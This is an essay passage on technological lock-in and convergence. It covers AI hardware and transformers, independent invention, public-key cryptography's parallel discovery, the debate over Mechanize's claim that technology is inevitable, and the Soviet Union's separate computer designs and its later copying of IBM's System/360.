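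Model designers now adapt the transformer to the chips as well. AI chips devote a massive share of their area to matrix multiplication (*LENS*, 2026), but a transformer also needs other steps, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. These steps are a small part of the calculation, but they can delay the rest unless the chip gives them a good deal of area too. *LENS* therefore replaces them with less demanding operations. Each change of this kind makes the transformer a little better suited to existing chips and gives chipmakers less reason to build anything different.

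The transformer has spread from text to pictures and sound. To process an image of 224 by 224 pixels, programmers cut it into 196 squares and feed these to the transformer as if they were words. Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that the field has mistaken convenience for a discovery about intelligence, and points out that the brain uses differently built regions for vision, movement and memory. Brain anatomy shows that specialised structures can work, but not that they would outperform a transformer on a computer. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* reports evidence that a transformer with enough data can learn much of the structure that other designs have built in.

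*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) concludes that in image generation, by contrast, chips followed the models rather than steering them. A chip takes two or three years to develop and model designs change faster, so hardware makers were always catching up. This is a fair objection to the idea that chipmakers choose which kind of AI wins. But the successive designs for image generation all relied heavily on matrix multiplication, so they ran well on the GPUs that researchers already had. The hardware lottery requires only that researchers drop whatever runs slowly, which can happen without any chipmaker intending it.

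*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips may entrench transformers at the expense of text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage roughly and then refines it instead of writing one word after another. The contrast is not quite right, because most text diffusion models use transformer layers. A chip that was good only at writing one word after another would put text diffusion at a disadvantage, but a GPU can run both kinds of model.

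Nobody knows how much, if anything, computing has lost through lock-in. GPUs were plainly the better choice for neural networks when researchers adopted them, and nobody has shown that capsule networks or any other alternative would have done better with equal investment. The hardware lottery is therefore at most second-degree path dependence, but the argument for parallel technology trees requires nothing stronger.

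### What has changed since 2025

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips still make up most of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI uses them for most of its work. But Epoch AI also found that Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Google owed this lead to TPUs, chips that it designed itself and runs with its own software. A large AI developer can evidently do without Nvidia's CUDA software if it can afford to build a replacement.

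TPUs, like GPUs, are built to multiply matrices. A transformer moves between the two without much trouble, and a capsule network would run poorly on both. In Stirling's terms, Google's chips add variety and balance but little disparity. They protect Google against a shortage of Nvidia chips or a fault in them, but do much less to help researchers test unusual ideas.

Models other than pure transformers have made some progress. A transformer compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, so doubling the length only doubles the work. By the end of 2025 both Nvidia and IBM had released language models that mix Mamba layers with transformer layers. Mamba's history still fits Hooker's account, because Gu and Dao redesigned the second version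 around matrix multiplication to make it faster on existing chips.

A more radical change could leave the whole stock of GPUs poorly suited to its work. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay from 2024, describes a scenario in which the best way to train AI becomes serial, with each step waiting for the last, so that extra GPUs do not help. If a special chip took 1 millisecond for a step that takes a GPU 50, a training run that lasts half a year on the special chip would take 25 years on the GPU. The essay puts the probability of such a shift below 25%. It suggests that a company spending over $100 billion on GPUs might sensibly spend $0.1 billion or more on access to a different kind of chip, made by Cerebras, as a hedge.

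### Emulators, compilers and newcomers

Users can sometimes leave a dominant design without anyone building a second ecosystem, if a gateway technology connects the old design to the new one. When IBM replaced its 704 computer with the incompatible 709 in 1958, for example, it offered an emulator that let the 709 run 704 programs. *Compatibility and Fragmentation in the AI Era* (Babbage, 2026) also describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, coped with a 709 and a British computer that could not share compiled programs. Its programmers adopted FORTRAN, a language that compilers could translate for either machine.

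Each programming language needed a separate compiler for each type of machine, so ten languages and ten machines would need a hundred compilers. Many modern compilers avoid this by using an *intermediate representation*, a common form between the language and the machine. Each language then needs one translator into the common form and each machine needs one out of it, which makes twenty. The maker of a new processor can therefore support a whole group of languages by writing one translator.

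Apple has changed the processors in its Macintosh computers three times, to PowerPC in 1994, to Intel in 2006 and to its own Arm-based chips from 2020. Each time it supplied software that ran most old programs on the new machines while developers caught up. Apple could do this because it controlled both the computer and the operating system and kept much of the benefit of switching, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. When a better processor was known and reachable, Apple took it, so there was no third-degree error. No company controls the internet in this way, which helps explain why its change of protocol has taken much longer.

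Arm, the family of processor designs that Apple adopted, developed alongside x86, the family that Intel began and that most Windows computers use. Arm first became dominant in mobile phones. Phones needed chips that used little power, and their buyers did not expect to run desktop programs, so the existing stock of x86 software gave x86 little advantage. Arm later spread to data centres, where firms often have the source code of the software they run and can recompile it. Like IPv6 in India, Arm did best where users had little to abandon.

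Gateways make it easier to move to another design, but somebody has to develop that design first. Arm began at Acorn, a small British computer company, in the 1980s, long before Apple needed it for the Macintosh. A gateway can also help an old design survive. Address sharing, which converts between private and public addresses, kept IPv4 going and worked so well that it removed much of the pressure to replace it.

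### AI assistants and the choice of software

AI now writes a large share of new software, and it could strengthen or weaken lock-in. Language models learn to program from existing code, most of which is in a few popular languages. In 2025, researchers gave models programming tasks and found that the models tended to choose Python and well-known libraries, even for some jobs that would suit another language better. In Arthur's model, this amounts to raising *r* and *s*, the value that each earlier user adds for the next one. Language models' advice leads to more Python code, which later models learn from. Newer models can read a library's manual and correct their own mistakes by running the code, so the bias may be smaller now.

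AI also makes it cheaper to move away from an established technology. Translating an old program used to require paying people to read it line by line. Much of this work suits language models, because the original program shows what the translation should do and existing tests can catch many of the errors. Google has adapted tens of thousands of its internal programs to run on Arm as well as x86, and has used AI to help. Babbage expects AI to help break down the barriers between architectures more generally.

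AI assistants probably affect lock-in differently at each layer of computing. Moving a program to another processor often means recompiling it, testing it and fixing what breaks. The language stays the same, so an assistant's tendency to choose Python does no harm. AI should therefore loosen the hold of instruction sets, and perhaps that of CUDA. With languages and libraries, an assistant is most useful for moving to one it handles well. A bank can leave COBOL, a business language from around 1960, more easily than before, but it will most likely move to Java or Python. A new language with few users has to be good enough to make up for the fact that assistants work less well with it.

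## If history ran again, would technology come out the same?

Lock-in determines which of several existing designs people go on using. Whether separate ecosystems would settle on different designs also depends on whether people working apart would come up with different things. Since nobody can rerun history, the evidence comes mostly from people who worked on the same problem without knowing about each other, and from one experiment that ran the same small market eight times.

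### Inventions that several people made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found 261 by 1961, and thought that a discovery made only once was the exception that needed explaining. Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

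Physics gives a plausible reason why people invent the same things independently. People who face the same problem at the same date have much the same materials, and only a few arrangements of them may work. Hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia both invented the blowgun, for example. *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how both padded a poisoned dart with fibre, held the pipe with two hands close to the mouth, and moved its far end in small circles to aim. Some inventions also depend on earlier ones, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread.

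In the same essay, Kelly tried to measure how similar the order of invention was on different continents. He took 53 prehistoric inventions that the archaeologist John Troeng had traced to independent origins in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. The sequences in these three regions had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation with the Americas, where 22 of the inventions also appeared, was 0.85.

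These figures are less impressive than they look, because Troeng's list contains only inventions that appeared in all three regions. It can show that those inventions came in a similar order, but not that most inventions recur. Kelly notes that wheeled carts, for example, never appeared in the Americas, although people there put wheels on toys. He uses this as evidence that they developed their other technology without outside help, but it is equally good evidence that a civilisation can do without something others find indispensable.

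Kelly also draws on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases of multiple discovery. The numbers of discoveries with two, three or more finders fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly infers that individual inventors are largely interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases with no finder. If possible discoveries had one finder each on average, 37% would have none, 37% would have exactly one and 26% would have two or more. No list of discoveries can include the ones with no finder, so Simonton's pattern would also fit a world in which many possible discoveries are never made.

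### How often does it happen?

Lists of independent discoveries cannot show how common they are, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that come closer to a full count. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, where scientists deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication.

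The same survey found that 63% of the scientists had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, and Kelly cites figures like this as strong evidence that repetition is normal. The two findings are compatible, because a scientist who ran forty projects, each with a 2.5% risk of being beaten, would have a 64% chance of it happening at least once.

Patent records lead to two very different estimates of how often inventions are reinvented. Between 2008 and 2017 the US patent office cited about 14% of a large sample of earlier patents as grounds for rejecting a newer application. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections caused the whole application to fail, so perhaps 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. A much lower estimate comes from *interference* cases, which the office used until 2013 to settle who had invented something first. It decided 1,329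 of them between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of some 6.3 million successful applications.

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took a different approach in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He went through about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list, and looked for other people who had worked on each one independently. (He also quotes the 0.02% as an annual rate, though it is a share of applications.)

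| Evidence | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | Another scientist gets there first during a project | about 2.5% per project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Teams work on closely related proteins at the same time | 2.9% of proteins |
| Rejected US patent applications | A later applicant fails because of an earlier patent | at most 8% of patents per decade |
| US interference cases | Two applicants claim the same invention | 0.02% of successful applications |
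| Potter's major inventions | Anyone else describes a workable idea, tries it or succeeds | 55% (105 of 190) |
| Potter's major inventions | Anyone else succeeds or nearly succeeds | 38% (72 of 190) |

Much of the disagreement comes from which ideas each method counts. The inventions Potter studied are all famous, and important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Potter also defines a repeat generously. He counts a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, over twenty years before Bell Labs made one that worked, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built it with the materials of the time.

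The patent figures probably miss many repeats, because an inventor who searches the records and finds the idea already taken will usually stop without filing. Coming second is also better rewarded in science than in industry. According to INSEAD Knowledge, scientific institutions can share credit among several teams, which is not true of technological inventions. On the other hand, the 8% could be too high, since some of the rejected applicants may have been adapting a patent they already knew about.

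Clancy uses the rates to ask what would happen if the discoverer of an idea had never worked on it. If somebody else had a 2 to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody would do so within twenty years would be 54 to 67%. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, it would be 12%. He concludes that a rerun would probably recover the ideas that people could see were important, and would often lose the rest. The serious losses would be ideas that looked minor at first and turned out to matter. Potter doubts that this is much of a risk, because his list includes some ideas of this kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of repeats. He calls this weak evidence, though, and his list includes only things that somebody did find.

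### The case for accident

The case that technology would come out differently starts with the number of possible inventions. *Are Technologies Inevitable* treats combining old technologies as an important source of new ones. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs, about 75 million sets of five and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Inventors can have tried only a tiny fraction of these, and Clancy argues that their search has been haphazard. A few of the ideas they find get an early lead, often by accident, and the lead then grows, much as in Arthur's model.

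Clancy thinks this argument goes too far if taken without limits. Nearly all the combinations may be useless, so searchers who start in different places could still end up with the same few good ones. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, and there are probably many ways to discover them. Human inventors can also survey the possibilities in advance, which evolution cannot do. Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably quite strong but has limits. A rerun could greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major paradigms would tend to appear eventually.

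Wars and closed borders have provided partial reruns of history. When the First World War divided European science, journals from enemy countries arrived over a year late, and the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers published on the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. Afterwards the topics stopped diverging but did not fully converge again.

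Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States had less contact for much longer. After the Iron Curtain fell, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Supporters of parallel technology trees hope for gains like this. But Clancy notes that the number of mathematics papers and their citations did not change much when the two communities came together, so the gains may have been large for a few specialists and small for the field. Soviet computers are a harder test, because they required factories as well as ideas, while mathematicians need little equipment.

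### Eight worlds and 48 songs

The Music Lab experiment ran the same small cultural market several times from the same starting point, which historians cannot do with history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. They ran the experiment twice. Each time, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where every song started with no downloads and people could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

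The experiment measured a song's quality by the independent group's choices. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group, and the hits differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. This stronger signal made success more unequal and harder to predict.

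Songs are an imperfect stand-in for technologies, and it is hard to say whether early luck matters more or less for technologies overall. A song does not improve when other people download it, and listeners could download as many as they liked, so early luck should matter more for technologies than it did for the songs. But engineers can measure a processor's speed and cost, which should make it harder for a bad processor to succeed than for a bad song.

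A more important limit is that all the worlds had the same 48 songs. The experiment shows that separate groups can choose differently from the same options, but it doesn't test whether they would have written different songs.

### Public-key cryptography, twice

Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman, but the agency kept their work secret until December 1997. GCHQ's invention could not have come from Diffie and Hellman's, which was later, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have invented it in parallel. The case is therefore an unusually clean test of whether two groups would find the same design.

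In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that it had seemed obvious to everyone that two people could not communicate secretly unless they already shared a secret. He got the idea that they could from a wartime Bell Telephone report about a way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so an eavesdropper hears only the noise. The recipient needs no prior secret because they help to do the scrambling. In January 1970 Ellis proved that ordinary written messages could be protected in the same way, but his proof used impossibly large look-up tables. He left the search for a practical method to colleagues who knew more number theory.

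*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) describes a way to send secret messages using a publicly announced number. The recipient picks two large primes and announces only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. With the small primes 5 and 7, *N* is 35. If the message is 2, the sender divides 2³⁵ by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily turn 18 back into 2, but an eavesdropper knows only *N*, and splitting a very large *N* into its primes takes far too long.

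Malcolm Williamson, a third GCHQ mathematician, described a different scheme on 21 January 1974 and later found a simpler one. In the simpler one, two people agree openly on a small number *x* and a large number *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *xᵃ* after division by *q*, and the other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *xᵃᵇ*, which they can use as a key, while an eavesdropper would have to work out *a* or *b* from the remainders.

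Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and a practical method that November. Ellis describes the method as identical to Williamson's simpler scheme, except that *q* had to be prime. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published RSA, which is Cocks's method with a free choice of the power to which the sender raises the message. The two groups arrived at nearly the same pair of designs, but in the opposite order.

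The academic and GCHQ work differed in some ways. Academics devised a family of schemes based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about choosing numbers that add up to a given total. GCHQ had not thought of these schemes, but their security turned out to be weak. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. Ellis's history of the British work does not mention an equivalent. The biggest difference was in how people used the invention. Bomgardner explains in *Non-Secret Encryption* that the ideas in Diffie and Hellman's paper became the foundation of most routine security on the internet, while GCHQ's version stayed in classified files.

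This is strong evidence of convergence, but only between groups with similar starting points. The two groups had learned much the same mathematics and worked on the same problem within a few years of each other. The match also weakens the case for separate development as protection against shared flaws, because a fast way to find the prime factors of large numbers would break both Cocks's method and RSA.

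### The argument over Mechanize

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. One of their examples is that in 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Another is that when the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, city grids, money, tax officials and standing armies.

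Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. From this they conclude that nobody can prevent AI that fully replaces human workers, and that people can only speed it up or wait for others to build it.

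A reply on the forum LessWrong argued that a few people and moments have an outsized effect on history, so small differences add up and technological paths diverge. A second LessWrong post, *human agency at stake*, disagreed and sided with Mechanize on convergence. It argues that automation will come sooner or later, but that where and how fast people use it, and who benefits, are still open. Single decisions can change history, as the reply says, but that doesn't settle whether technology would come out the same, because an accident can delay an invention for a century without changing what people eventually invent.

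Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the evidence that societies converge on the same technologies. The Maya built long, straight, paved roads but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they lacked animals to pull them, but Drago points out that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas and used them to carry loads instead. He also argues that societies can change the order in which technologies arrive, as governments did when they subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels. He calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable because its supporters can say that a missing technology will still arrive and that an abandoned one never offered a decisive advantage.

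Drago is right that a prediction with no date is hard to refute. Barnett and colleagues do give dates in one case. Enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This shows that somebody used the computing power quickly, but not that any other group would have used it in the same way. The words "in roughly the same way" are the weakest part of their claim. In their own account of writing, Mesopotamians used clay tablets, Egyptians used papyrus and the Chinese used bamboo strips.

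### Capabilities and designs

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a capability arrives from which design for it wins. Kelly himself thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but not Edison's version with its carbonised bamboo filament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability if research continues, likewise doesn't predict which designs will provide those capabilities.

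Wartime nuclear research shows that teams can reach the same result independently and use it differently. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself, though they wrote it differently and made different assumptions. Four teams largely ignored it as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to build the bomb.

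If history ran again, some parts of computing would probably come out the same and others could differ. Cryptographers need a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and few candidates have survived attack, so separate groups are likely to choose the same ones. Many different instruction sets would work, just as many railway gauges would, so separate ecosystems could easily settle on different ones. That variety would do more to stop a flaw in one processor from affecting everyone than to reveal a better way to compute.

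## What did the Soviet Union's separate computing ecosystem build?

The Soviet Union is the best historical test of whether separate ecosystems settle on different designs. For about twenty years, its engineers built computers from Soviet parts, largely to their own designs. Then, in the late 1960s, the government decided to reproduce IBM's System/360. The strength of this test depends partly on how much the engineers knew about Western machines.

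### How isolated were the engineers?

Sergei Lebedev, who led the early work, had previously studied the stability of power grids. According to the online history *BESM (Bolshaya Elektronno-Schetnaya Mashina / Big Electronic Computing Machine)*, he learned from foreign magazines in 1948 that Western scientists were designing electronic computers, and he set his laboratory in Kiev to do the same. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) reprints the minutes of a secret meeting in January 1951, where Lebedev said he had data on 18 American machines, but that it read like advertising and didn't explain how they were built. He also said that the American ENIAC multiplied two numbers in 5.5 milliseconds and EDVAC in 4, while his own machine took 8 or 9.

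Lebedev therefore knew that electronic computers worked and roughly how fast they were, but he had to design the circuits himself. It is less clear where he got the idea of a stored program, which keeps the machine's instructions in memory so that a new task needs no rewiring. Malinovsky credits Lebedev himself with the idea, because John von Neumann's 1946 papers did not appear in the open Soviet press until the 1950s. But Lebedev also read foreign publications, so this isn't conclusive.

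After its first few years, Soviet computing was isolated from Western hardware much more than from Western ideas. Contact with the West increased from the mid-1950s. Soviet engineers described their computers at a conference in Darmstadt in 1955, and American specialists toured Soviet computing centres in 1958 and 1959. The engineer V. K. Levin recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that by the end of the 1960s ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. Machines and parts were much harder to get. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, puts computers among the goods whose export to communist countries the West controlled most tightly.

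### The machines

Lebedev's first computer, the MESM, passed its first test in November 1950 and went into service at the end of 1951. It had 6,000 vacuum tubes, which made the room so hot that the staff removed part of the ceiling. One of its first jobs was to compute a probability table for artillery, which took about 250,000 operations and two and a half hours.

Lebedev then moved to Moscow, where his team completed the BESM-1 in 1952. It differed from its best-known American contemporary, the IAS machine that von Neumann's team built at Princeton. The BESM-1 stored numbers in *floating-point* form, with a separate scale factor, much as people write 3.2 × 10⁵, so programmers did not have to keep track of the decimal point. Each instruction also contained three addresses, so a single instruction could add the number in cell 5 to the number in cell 9 and put the result in cell 12. The IAS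 machine needed three instructions for this because each contained only one address, but its instructions were short enough to fit two in a word, the group of digits that a computer handles as a unit.

| Machine | Digits | Word | Number format | Addresses per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAS machine, Princeton | binary | 40 digits | fixed-point | 1 |
| BESM-1, 1952 | binary | 39 digits | floating-point | 3 |
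| Setun, 1958 | ternary | 18 digits | fixed-point | 1 |
| BESM-6, 1967 | binary | 48 digits | floating-point | 1 |

The BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967, was the high point of Lebedev's line of computers. It carried out about a million instructions a second, ten times as many as any other Soviet computer in regular production. It began each instruction before finishing the previous one, a technique now called pipelining, which Lebedev called the principle of the water pipe. Kuzminsky (2023), in *О нескольких поколениях больших ЭВМ в СССР и РФ* ("On several generations of large computers in the USSR and Russia"), puts it ahead of the CDC 3600, a large American scientific computer of 1963. But the CDC 6600, released in 1964, ran about two million instructions a second. The best Soviet machine thus came about three years after the best American one and was half as fast, a smaller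 gap than those that followed.

The BESM-6 and the American CDC 3600 both used 48-bit words, although Kuzminsky argues that the BESM-6 was wholly original and that even its word length was different. Lebedev's team may have known the American design, or may have wanted the same precision for scientific work.

In the second part of his *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the last chief designer of the Soviet IBM-compatible series, counts 454 BESM-6s sold by 1983. Some histories report that factories built 355, but he gives that as the number in use at the end of the 1970s.

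### Setun and MIR

In December 1958, Nikolai Brusentsov's small team at Moscow State University finished Setun, an unusual Soviet computer that used *balanced ternary*, a number system with the digits −1, 0 and 1. The places are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Since 25 = 27 − 3 + 1, Setun would write it as 1, 0, −1, 1. Reversing the sign of every digit gives −25, so the machine needed no separate minus sign. Rounding is also easy. Replacing the last digit of 25 with zero gives 1, 0, −1, 0, or 24, the nearest multiple of 3.

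*SETUN's reflections*, a study of how Western scientists saw the machine, quotes reports by American visitors, who heard two explanations for the choice of three digits. One was that base 3 uses equipment most efficiently. If a two-state part costs 2 units and a three-state part costs 3, the saving is hardly worth the trouble. Numbers up to a million need 20 binary digits, which cost 40 units, or 13 ternary digits, which cost 39.

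The more convincing explanation is that ternary suited the poor parts available. Setun stored and processed digits in magnetic cores, small rings that hold a digit by the direction of their magnetism. Soviet cores were not good enough to work singly, so each digit needed a pair, and a pair can easily represent three states. On this account, numbers up to a million would take 40 cores in binary but only 26 in ternary. With better cores, binary would need only one per digit, or 20 in total, so ternary lost its main advantage once the parts improved.

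Factories had built only about 50 Setuns when production ended in 1965. The design had some influence abroad. *SETUN's reflections* examined 44 Western publications on ternary computing from 1958 to 1977 and found that 13 mentioned the machine directly.

The MIR machines, which Viktor Glushkov's institute in Kiev developed from the mid-1960s, differed from Western computers in how people used them. Engineers typed problems into these small computers in something close to ordinary mathematical notation, which the hardware executed directly, without a compiler. The MIR-2, of 1969, could also rearrange and differentiate formulas, whereas most computers of its size did only numerical calculations.

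Soviet designers chose different number systems, word lengths and instructions from Western designers, but agreed with them on larger matters. Both stored programs in memory, used vacuum tubes and then transistors, and adopted magnetic cores as main memory. Both also came to want families of compatible machines. In Penza, Bashir Rameev developed the Ural-11, -14 and -16 as a family of partly compatible machines, though their speed was limited. Soviet engineers knew from the start that Western computers existed, so the agreement on stored programs and electronic logic is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. The differences are stronger evidence of divergence, since they persisted even as Western designs became easier to read about.

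### The decision to follow IBM

By the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their components, and more than 30 factories were making them. Most of the machines could not run one another's programs or share equipment such as tape drives. The BESM-6 used 6-bit bytes and the Minsk-32 used 7-bit bytes, while IBM's System/360 used 8-bit bytes.

Accounts date the Soviet decision to copy IBM anywhere from 1966 to 1969 because it was made in several steps. The first part of the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* describes those steps in order.

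- In 1966 the state plan called for a design for a compatible series, named Ryad ("row"). Lebedev's institute was to lead it but showed little interest.
- On 27 January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture.
- On 30 December 1967 the Council of Ministers issued decree 1180-420, which set the whole industry's targets and assigned the new machines to institutes.
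- In January 1969 the chief designers from the Soviet Union and its Eastern European partners adopted the architecture for a joint series, the ES EVM, or Unified System of Electronic Computers.
- In December 1969 the radio industry minister confirmed the choice, after Rameev had challenged it.

The main reason for making Soviet computers compatible with IBM's System/360 was software. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that the Soviet Union's stock of programs was at about the American level of 1960. Compatible machines could run existing System/360 programs, and engineers would no longer have to rewrite everything for each Soviet design. Tests also showed that System/360 programs took up between a third and two-thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on two Soviet machines, the BESM-6 and the Vesna. Officials also worried about how few computers the country produced. Mstislav Keldysh,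 president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that the Soviet Union made 22 times fewer computers than the United States, with 65 times less computing power.

Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, found in declassified files that officials considered three options: concentrating on Soviet designs, buying foreign machines and copying them, or buying licences along with the documents, equipment and software. The radio industry ministry preferred licences because they were cheaper and faster. But Levin, who led the first design for the series, recalls that the government never provided enough foreign currency. Soviet engineers therefore worked from IBM's published documents and designed their own circuits to behave the same way.

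The opponents had different objections. Lebedev doubted that compatibility was worth having. According to the second part of Levin's *Essay*, he thought large and small computers would solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. IBM's customers showed that this was a poor prediction. Rameev and the deputy minister Mikhail Sulim accepted a foreign design but preferred those of Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens, which were willing to help. Levin plays down this quarrel because the ICL and Siemens machines were so similar to IBM's. By 1969 the argument was largely about where to get help with an IBM-like design.

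The participants still disagree about whether the decision was a mistake. Malinovsky, who worked with Lebedev and Glushkov in Kiev, blames it in part for the Soviet decline, and Cappiello quotes Sulim's later view that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." Przhijalkovskiy and Levin, who built the new series, defend it, and both sides have reputations at stake. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude in *How IBM Won* that the authorities ignored other options that leading scientists had proposed. But the decree did not abandon Soviet designs. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) read its full text for *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* and found that it planned more BESM-6, Ural, Minsk and MIR machines, as well as dozens of new factories.

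### What copying achieved

The ES series greatly increased the number of Soviet computers. In the third part of his review, Przhijalkovskiy counts 16,919 Soviet and Bulgarian ES machines by 1997, against about 6,000 in all the earlier Soviet families he lists. By 1979 the series made up 72% of the country's computers.

The ES series started poorly, however. In 1971 factories made 5 of the 20 ES-1020s planned. The machine cost one and a half times as much as the older and faster Minsk-32, and six delivered to customers in 1972 stood idle because they came without software. Scientists had to wait until 1977, when the ES-1060 was completed, for a Soviet ES machine faster than the BESM-6.

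Copying did not close the gap with IBM. The first ES computer passed its tests in 1971, seven years after IBM announced System/360. The first Soviet equivalents of its successor, System/370, arrived in 1977, again seven years after IBM's announcement. Some delay is unavoidable, because copying cannot start until the original exists. The Soviet Union still extended the approach to other machines. From 1974 planners based a line of small computers on the American PDP-11, and from 1986 factories made copies of the IBM PC.

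Compatibility did help users when the Soviet industry collapsed. About 1,500 of them replaced their ES machines with cheap second-hand IBM computers, which could run much of the software they already had.

### Why did the separate line end?

Weak components explain much of the Soviet lag in computing. In 1974 a Polish team completed the ES-1032, which had the same architecture as the Soviet machines but used chips from Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and input-output channels fitted in one cabinet. The Soviet ES-1033, completed two years later, was only about 10% faster but needed three cabinets, 50% more floor space and 40 kilovolt-amperes of power instead of 23. The Polish machine also had better circuit boards and memory, so chips were not the only difference, but the architecture cannot explain the gap because both machines shared it. A separate Soviet architecture would have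 had to use the same inferior parts and would also have fallen behind, which weakens the claim that copying IBM caused the lag.

Isolation was only partly responsible for the poor components. The Western embargo made good chips and chipmaking equipment difficult to buy, but Poland still got the chips. Soviet military rules forbade foreign parts that had no Soviet equivalent, even though the armed forces bought only about a fifth of the machines. Przhijalkovskiy reports that Soviet chips often failed because the domestic chemical industry did not reliably supply the plastic that sealed them.

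Planning failures came more from the Soviet system than from isolation. Funding for the 1967 programme fell to little more than a third of what the government had promised, and in 1968 builders completed 90,000 square metres of factory space instead of 126,000. The ministry that made chips resisted designing hundreds of specialised types for computers because it could not profit from small batches. A Western computer company could have gone to another supplier. Amdahl and Fujitsu had sold computers with such chips since 1976, but the first experimental Soviet machine to use them appeared in 1988.

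The Soviet industry made each computer design on a small scale, partly because isolation left it with few customers outside the Eastern bloc, and partly because it divided its large home market among many incompatible designs. When Sulim tried to merge the Moscow institutes to develop a single series, their directors refused, fearing that their own projects would disappear. In terms of Arthur's model, no Soviet design had enough users to benefit much from increasing returns.

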